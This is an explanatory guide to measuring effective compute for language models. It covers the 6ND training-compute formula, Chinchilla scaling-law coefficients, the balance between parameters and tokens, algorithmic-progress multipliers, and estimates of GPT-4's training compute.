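# How to convert the training-compute gap between language models into effective compute

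## What effective compute measures and why forecasters use it

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, adjusted for how well the developer's methods turned that arithmetic into performance. AI forecasters use it to compare models, mostly language models, which are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually state the gap between two models in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A typical question is how many OOMs separate a model with 7 billion parameters from one with 70 billion, or either from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

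Careful people give answers of 1, 1.5 and 2 OOMs for the step from 7 to 70 billion parameters alone. Their arithmetic is correct, but they are counting different things, and the models' names don't determine which one to count.

### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and loss

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters, so a "7B" model has an N of seven billion. During training, the model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts every next token. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. The average error is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

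Developers measure training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For a standard model, the total is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two 70B models can therefore differ tenfold in training compute if one developer used ten times as much text. A factor of x is log10(x) orders of magnitude, so 3x is about 0.5, 30x is about 1.5, and 100x is 2. Half an order of magnitude is about 3x, though intuition may suggest 5x.

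A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from N and D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. In their formula, part of the loss is irreducible because no model can always predict the next word of ordinary text, and the rest shrinks as parameters or tokens increase.

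### Three quantities in the same unit

Physical compute is the number of FLOP a developer actually spent. Gopher, a 280B model from DeepMind, took about 5.8 × 10^23.

The compute-optimal equivalent corrects that number for how the developer divided the compute between model size and training text. For a given number of FLOP, one split yields the lowest loss, and a run with that split is compute-optimal. Any other run could have reached the same predicted loss with the same recipe and less compute, if the compute had been divided better. That smaller amount is the run's compute-optimal equivalent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual rule of thumb for the best split as about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two. Many developers now deliberately go far above 20, a practice known as overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run.

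Overtraining can make a model's physical compute much larger than its compute-optimal equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a developer could match the performance of Chinchilla, a 70B model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a model that takes 2 OOMs more compute to train and 1 OOM less to run. That model would have a hundred times Chinchilla's physical compute but the same compute-optimal equivalent.

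Effective compute also accounts for differences in training recipe, meaning the architecture, the training method, the data and the rule for dividing the compute budget. It is the compute that a stated reference recipe would need to match a model's performance. Suppose a developer in 2023 uses 10^23 FLOP to train a model that performs as well as one trained with a 2020 recipe on 10^24 FLOP. The 2023 model has 10^23 FLOP of physical compute and, relative to the 2020 recipe, 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

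### Where the measure came from

The idea of effective compute in its present form comes from two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020). In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they trained a series of image classifiers and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. To combine this trend with the growth of computing budgets, they imagined a developer who scales up the models of 2012 to the capabilities of 2018 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The growth in effective compute is the compute this would take divided by the compute used in the largest experiments of 2012. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and algorithms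 had become 25 times more efficient, which multiply to a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or about 6.9 OOMs.

They called that product more speculative than the rest of the paper, with good reason. The factor of 25 came from image classification at a 2012 level of accuracy, while the largest experiments of the period included systems for playing games. In machine translation they had found a 61-fold gain in three years. Measuring the gain on another task would have changed the multiplier, and so the effective compute calculated for the same experiments.

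Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, then replaced the single yardstick with a statistical model. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu defined an "effective compute budget" as a weighted sum of the logarithm of physical compute and the number of years since 2012. The ratio of the two weights converts a year of research into an equivalent multiple of physical compute. They estimated that innovations halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

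Forecasters of general AI took up effective compute through Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report defines effective compute as software times physical compute, so one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to get from readily performing 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to performing all of them. He measured that gap in effective compute, with a best guess of 4 OOMs and a plausible range of 1 to 8, and then estimated how fast developers would cross it. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing it would take eight years. His full simulation, in which AI takes over part of the research, gives a median of about three years.

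Forecasters use effective compute because it combines spending, falling chip prices and research, which all raise capabilities but are measured in different units. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add, and a forecaster can extend each trend separately and then combine them into one number. That number also serves as a scale for capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts GPT-4 perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above GPT-3.5 and, from the models' exam results, infers a gain of about one human standard deviation per OOM, with large error bars. Physical compute alone would be a poor scale for this comparison because it leaves out the improvement in methods between the two models. Effective compute relies on an assumption, which Davidson states, that enough compute would have sufficed to build general AI with the ideas of 2020 and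 that better software only reduces the amount needed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, brought the concept into the scaling law itself. They replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, each equal to the real quantity times a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀)),

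where Y is the date, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ are rates of progress. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. From some 230 language models they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14. Under these definitions a model's multiplier depends on its date alone. Two models from the same month get the same multiplier even if one laboratory had much better methods, which makes the estimate a reasonable description of the field and a blunt tool for comparing two particular models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds a more direct check, a search for later models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less training compute.

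### Why the figure needs a reference recipe and a performance measure

None of these definitions specifies the recipe that supplies the reference FLOP or the performance level at which the comparison takes place. Effective compute has no numerical value until both are chosen.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the general relation. If a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match an old method's performance at compute C, then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. A run that spends X FLOP with the new method has an effective compute E, relative to the old method, that satisfies E/f(E) = X. If f is 10 at every scale, E is 10X, which is Davidson's product. If f changes with scale, no single multiplier converts X to E for all runs.

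Their experiments suggest that it does change for at least one large innovation. They compared the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so any figure for frontier scale rests on extrapolation. Whatever the exact figure, the measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers all use the same mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of its parameters for each token). The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

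The estimate depends as much on the performance level chosen as on the recipe. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the pace of progress in the AlexNet study could vary by a factor of about ten between an easy accuracy threshold and a hard one. Hernandez and Brown report a smaller effect. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, close to its final 79.1%. Had its developers stopped there, the measured 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. An old recipe may never reach a modern level of performance with any amount of compute, in which case the modern model's effective compute relative to it is infinite.

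For 7B, 70B and GPT-4, the sensible reference is the training recipe of the smaller models. When the 7B and 70B models come from the same family and share data and methods, the algorithmic multiplier is the same for both and cancels, so only physical compute and its division between parameters and tokens matter. GPT-4 has no 70B counterpart with the same data and methods, so the comparison from 70B to GPT-4 requires the multiplier, and the uncertainty in the multiplier carries over to the result.

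### What "Chinchilla-style data efficiency" can mean

The Chinchilla paper changed how developers divide their budgets. People now refer to its "data efficiency" when they mean proportional growth, rebalancing or sample efficiency, and using one phrase for these three separate ideas causes much of the confusion about OOM counts.

The paper's central result, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is that a developer should double the training tokens for every doubling of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters then needs ten times the text, so compute rises a hundredfold, or 2 OOMs. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Under their scaling law, ten times the parameters takes about 22 times the compute, or 1.35 OOMs. The 2 OOMs are the compute that the larger model uses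 when its developer follows the proportional rule, and they include no efficiency gain. If the developer trains both models on the same text, the physical compute gap is 1 OOM.

Rebalancing parameters and training tokens saves compute once, for a developer whose budget was badly divided. Gopher had 280B parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and it beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the frontier models of their time. Gundlach and colleagues get 3.7, and Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a widely read forecasting essay, gives 3 or more. The saving is between 0.3 and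 0.6 orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI equates with 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Sample efficiency means learning more from each token, or from each image in older work. Hernandez and Brown use "data efficiency" to mean needing fewer passes through the training set. This differs from compute efficiency because the compute used per pass can also change. In their figures, GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, matched AlexNet after 11 times fewer passes, but each pass used about 2.6 times as many FLOP, so the overall gain in compute efficiency was only 4.3-fold. Chinchilla's scaling law assumes a given dataset and training method, so it can't be used to estimate gains in sample efficiency. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication study, cites evidence that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

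If a 7B and a 70B model both follow the 20-token rule, the gap between them is 2 OOMs, because the larger model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens. The mistaken answer of 1.5 OOMs comes from counting 1 OOM for the parameters and adding half an OOM for "Chinchilla efficiency." That half is the gain a developer gets by moving from a bad split between parameters and data to a good one at a fixed budget, so increasing model size doesn't produce it.

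A figure between 1 and 2 OOMs can still be correct for another reason. Suppose a 7B model and a 70B model were both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The physical gap is then exactly 1 OOM, but the 70B model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the 7B model on 200. The 7B model is overtrained, so a compute-optimal model could match its performance with less compute. The corrected gap is therefore wider than 1 OOM, by an amount that depends on the scaling law.

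### The order of the conversion

For each model, effective compute is a product of three factors, C × b × m. C is the physical compute. The balance factor b is the compute-optimal equivalent divided by C, so it equals 1 for a perfectly divided run and less for any other. The multiplier m gives the number of FLOP under the reference recipe that one well-divided FLOP of the model's own recipe is worth. Between model 1 and model 2 the factors become a sum:

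gap in OOMs = log10(C₂/C₁) + log10(b₂/b₁) + log10(m₂/m₁).

The conversion takes the terms from left to right. The forecaster starts with parameters and tokens, or with an outside estimate if the developer has published neither, as with GPT-4, and converts them into physical compute. A scaling law then gives the balance factors. The forecaster next applies the multiplier for the chosen reference recipe and performance level, which must exclude any gain already in the balance factor. Published totals often include such a gain. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, count the 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who has already corrected for balance would count it twice. The last step is to compare the sum with the two models' performance. A gap of 2 OOMs that hardly shows in any test suggests a mistake in one of the terms or a test that cannot detect the difference.

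## Counting the physical compute of each model

Forecasters estimate a model's physical compute, the C in the conversion, in two ways. If the developer published the number of parameters and training tokens, they use those to calculate how many operations the training required. If it published only the hardware details, they multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. OpenAI published the parameters and tokens for GPT-3, its 2020 model, so the first method takes one line of arithmetic. It didn't publish the inputs to either method for GPT-4, and the usual figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP comes from leaks.

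### Where 6ND comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers has about n × m parameters. For each token, the chip performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by one of the incoming numbers and adds the result to a running sum. A forward pass, which runs one token through the whole model, therefore takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the model's number of parameters.

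Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the prediction error. At every layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the chip uses in the calculation for the previous layer. Each of these takes about as much compute as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token. The two passes together take about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Changing the parameters takes relatively little compute, because developers add up the adjustments from a large batch of tokens and apply them together.

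GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch's dataset has almost the same number, 3.14 × 10^23, which the forecasting essay *GPT-4 Predictions* also uses.

Units cause some avoidable errors. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total, or lowers it by 0.3 OOMs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state a chip's speed. Other papers use the petaFLOP-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOP-days.

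### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is part of the attention mechanism, where a transformer compares each token with others in the same sequence. These comparisons use no parameters, so a formula based on N doesn't count them. One can work out the size of the omission from Epoch AI's operation counts for each type of layer. In an ordinary transformer of width d (the number of values that represent each token), one layer takes about 24d² FLOP per token for the operations that 6ND covers and 4Ld for the comparisons, where L is the sequence length in tokens. The omitted compute is therefore L/(6d) times the counted compute.

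For a model with a width of 8,192 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, this comes to 8%, or 0.03 OOMs. With sequences of 128,000 tokens, the comparisons would take 2.6 times as much compute as everything else, and 6ND would be too low by 0.56 OOMs. That is an upper limit, because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so efficient software can skip half of the comparisons. Developers also tend to use long sequences only for a short phase near the end of training. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a recent open model, reports that long-context training took about 2,000 of the model's 250,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip most developers train on).

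Embeddings cause a small error in the other direction. The first layer of a language model is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Its entries count as parameters, but the chip looks them up without doing any arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and rows of 4,096 numbers, the table has 131 million parameters, about 2% of a 7B model. The share is much larger in the tiny models that researchers train for experiments.

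Whether to count recomputation is more a question of definition than of error. Chips have limited memory, so developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N per token, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, an increase of a third, or 0.12 OOMs. Forecasters normally leave it out because the repeated work doesn't affect the trained model.

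To check the procedure, Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models both from their architecture and from their hardware. The two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, or 0.23 OOMs. This difference is small compared with a gap of 1 or 2 OOMs between models, and much of it would cancel out when comparing two models of similar design.

### Which parameters, tokens and phases to count

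In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those in the few blocks, or experts, that process a given token. Epoch AI leaves out the other experts because they do no arithmetic for that token. Using the total parameter count instead can inflate the compute estimate several times over. For GPT-4, the reported figures would put the error at 0.8 OOMs.

D includes repeated tokens, so three passes over 4 trillion distinct tokens give a D of 12 trillion. Announcements often give a single "dataset size" without saying whether it includes repeats. Epoch's version of the formula multiplies by the number of passes, which is correct if the dataset size counts only distinct tokens but counts repeats twice if the developer has already included them.

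Post-training compute is harder to count. After pre-training, the long phase of next-token prediction that 6ND describes, developers train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N, so each token takes about 8N if the developer trains on it and 2N if the developer throws it away. The D that developers report for pre-training includes none of these tokens. Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that synthetic data raises the same problem, because 6ND leaves out the compute that another model used to write the training text.

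Whether to count post-training compute hardly matters for models of GPT-3's generation, because their post-training was short, but it matters a good deal for recent ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Epoch's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main training figure. A forecaster can include post-training or leave it out, but has to do the same for both models. For a step from 7B to 70B to GPT-4, counting only pre-training is sensible, since developers rarely publish enough to calculate the rest. For a reasoning model, which is trained heavily by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, counting only pre-training could leave out a large part of the compute.

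C should include only the final training run, not experiments or abandoned runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run once you include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. This extra compute, up to 0.6 OOMs, belongs in an estimate of a laboratory's budget. Epoch AI also uses "training compute" for the final run only.

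### Estimating compute from the hardware

When N or D is missing, the forecaster can use

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the manufacturer's specifications. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, which Epoch AI estimates at 30 to 50% for large training runs.

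Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumes a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

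If the true utilisation were 50%, the estimate would be 1.7 times higher, or 0.22 OOMs. The number format can matter more, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. OpenAI didn't say which format it used, so Epoch assumed 16-bit based on the date and the size of the company. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers also didn't report the format, Epoch thinks the format could change the estimate by a factor of 4, or 0.6 OOMs.

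EngGPT2 provides a test of the default utilisation of 30%. At the A100's peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second, its 250,000 GPU-hours would yield 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers report 5.7 × 10^22 over all phases, which implies an average utilisation of 20%. They attribute the low utilisation in post-training to small batches, frequent synchronisation between chips and slow text generation. A forecaster who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.5, or 0.17 OOMs.

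Epoch gives every entry in its database a 90% interval, which widens the more its staff had to assume. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way (0.5 OOMs), "Likely" within a factor of 10 (1 OOM) and "Speculative" within a factor of 31 (1.5 OOMs). An estimate based on known hardware still counts as "Confident" if only the utilisation is missing.

### How forecasters arrived at GPT-4's figure

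OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Most of the details in circulation come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a July 2023 article by Patel and Wong in SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter. They wrote that they had gathered information "from many sources". The technical part was paywalled, but its contents soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin.

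The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises the leak. GPT-4 has 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, uses two of them for any one token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, a weaker source that relays the same details, adds 55 billion parameters that all tokens share. The two headline numbers follow from these by addition:

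total parameters: 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion, or about 1.8 trillion

active parameters: 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion, or about 280 billion.

According to the leaked text, the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, including repeated passes over the data, so 6ND gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistakenly using the total parameter count for N would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Estimating compute from hardware gives nearly the same result. HackerNoon reports that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A table in *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), taken from a compilation by Thompson, lists 25,000 chips, 95 days and 57 million GPU-hours, though the last number is just the product of the other two. At peak speed, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. At 34% utilisation, which is ordinary for a run of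 this size, they would perform 2.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate, also based on hardware and duration, is 2.1 × 10^25.

The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it appears. HackerNoon's account of the leak gives the parameters, tokens, chips and training time, so both calculations may rely on the same source. Someone could also have worked out the token count from the hardware and the model's size, in which case the calculations would agree even if the count were wrong.

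Sources outside the leak give it some support, but mostly for the total parameter count, which doesn't enter the compute calculation. In June 2023, before the SemiAnalysis article, the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. In March 2024 Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote of "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post that Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* quotes, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it. If Hotz's version were right and each token passed through two of the eight experts, GPT-4 would have 440 billion active parameters and, with the same 13 trillion tokens, a training compute of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

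Inflection, another AI company, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. On that assumption, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Inflection may have based its 40% figure on the same rumours as everyone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in his March 2024 keynote that a model with trillions of parameters would require about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. He didn't name OpenAI in that passage, but few models other than GPT-4 fitted the description.

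These figures all lie between 2 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25. If the reported chips and dates are correct, varying the utilisation from 30% to 50% gives almost the same range, 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25. Because the chips and dates are unconfirmed, a somewhat wider range of 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 is defensible. The central value is 2.1 × 10^25, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two (0.3 OOMs) in either direction.

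Epoch's documentation is more cautious and lists GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's training compute, and the high end is above Epoch's estimate for any model up to mid-2025. This range describes Speculative estimates as a class, and the evidence for GPT-4 supports a much narrower one. The wide range is still a fair warning about the quality of the sources, because a forecaster who distrusts the leak altogether has little other evidence.

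The physical compute gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is then a factor of 67, or 1.8 OOMs, with a range of 1.5 to 2.1 OOMs.

### How fast physical compute grows, and the newest estimates

The trend across the field is a rough check on any single estimate. From a database of notable models published between 2010 and May 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. The details vary with the selection of models:

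| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at any time | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

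The training compute of language models as a whole grew at a high rate because they started late. They were small in 2017, caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, and then grew at about the same pace as the rest. Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending and partly because of better chips.

If training compute grew 4 to 5x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. This fits the estimate of GPT-4's compute, but the check isn't fully independent because GPT-4 is one of the models used to estimate the trend.

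Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties. A 2025 version of the list has 33 models. The largest is xAI's Grok-3, which was released in February 2025 and trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 22 times the training compute of GPT-4, or 1.3 OOMs more, in just under two years, a growth rate of about 5x a year.

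Many of the other figures on the list are less reliable, because the developers disclosed neither parameters nor hardware. For some closed models, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores. It fitted curves relating scores to compute in models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the closed model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true value was 1.0 × 10^24.

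A compute estimate inferred from a model's benchmark scores should not be used as C in the conversion. It measures how much compute models with a known recipe needed to reach the same scores, so it is closer to effective compute than to physical compute. A forecaster who multiplied it by an algorithmic gain would count that gain twice. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, is of this kind. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, a spread of 0.7 OOMs.

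The list has no entry for a closed model released in 2026. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to September 2026 gives 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run, which can be checked against the available hardware. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026. At 40 such runs a month, a site used only for one training run would perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. To stay on the trend, a developer would have to use such a site for longer, train across several sites or use a faster number format than the 16-bit one Lee assumes. The trend is also a poor guide to any single release, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Without disclosed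 hardware or token counts, a physical compute figure for a closed model of 2026 is an extrapolation, and an error of 1 OOM would not be surprising.

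## Correcting for the balance of parameters and tokens

The balance factor b is the ratio of the compute-optimal equivalent to the physical compute. A forecaster can calculate it from the parameter count N and the token count D with the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper. For Gopher, b is about 0.5, so a run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same predicted loss with about half the compute.

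### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their 400-odd models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and used three methods to find the best model size for a given compute budget. In the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one. For each budget, the best size is at the bottom of a U-shaped curve of loss against size, because small models lack capacity and large ones use up the compute before training on enough text. In the third, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs.

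The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 under the three methods. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. The second method gave 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the data.

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods estimated the best model size as 67B, 63B and 40B parameters. Gopher has 280B, which by the first method would be the best size only for a budget 17 times larger. DeepMind tested the prediction with Chinchilla. Besides its lead on MMLU, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a public collection of documents, though Hoffmann and colleagues give that result less weight because a model trained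 on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test documents.

DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters more precisely during training and changed the tokeniser slightly. In smaller tests, the first two changes lowered the loss by themselves. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore comes from algorithmic progress and belongs in the multiplier m.

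### The loss formula and its two sets of coefficients

The third method is the one that matters for the conversion, because it predicts the loss of any combination of parameters and tokens, including badly balanced ones. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The last two terms add up to the reducible loss, R. With an α of about 0.35, ten times the parameters shrink the parameter term to 45% of its former size but leave the token term unchanged, so adding parameters alone eventually does little to reduce the loss.

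Two sets of coefficients are in use:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Replication | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The second set comes from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the original fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than the formula could explain, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

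The original coefficients fit these runs badly, mostly because of rounding. The paper's main text rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the token term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens, because the exponent applies to such a large number. The rest of the misfit came from the fitting itself, and it affects even the unrounded coefficients in the table. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, and the resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the original paper reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the growth exponent. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

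The replication's coefficients are the better default, but they are imprecise. B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. The formula's predictions are less uncertain because errors in B and β largely offset each other. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose to 12,530 and β to 0.452, but the optimal number of tokens per parameter moved only to 25.6.

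### Deriving the compute-optimal equivalent

Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens. Compute, 6ND, stays the same. The parameter term falls by α percent of its value, and the token term rises by β percent of its value. If the fall is bigger than the rise, the change was worth making, and the developer should continue. At the best split the two cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

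This condition gives the optimal number of tokens for any model size. With the replication's coefficients, a 1B model should have 23 tokens per parameter, a 7B model 21, a 70B model 18 and a 1-trillion-parameter model 16. The usual rule of 20 is a rounded version of these numbers. The original coefficients give 66 for a 70B model (*Chinchilla Scaling* gives about 70). This was an early sign that something was wrong, because DeepMind had followed its other two methods and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The uncertainty grows with scale, and for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the replication is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

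The same condition fixes how the reducible loss divides between the two terms. In a compute-optimal run, the parameter term makes up β/(α+β) of R and the token term makes up α/(α+β), or 51% and 49% with the replication's coefficients. One can therefore start from any value of R and work back to the parameters and tokens of the compute-optimal run that would reach it:

N* = (A(1 + α/β)/R)^(1/α)

D* = (B(1 + β/α)/R)^(1/β)

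compute-optimal equivalent = 6N*D*.

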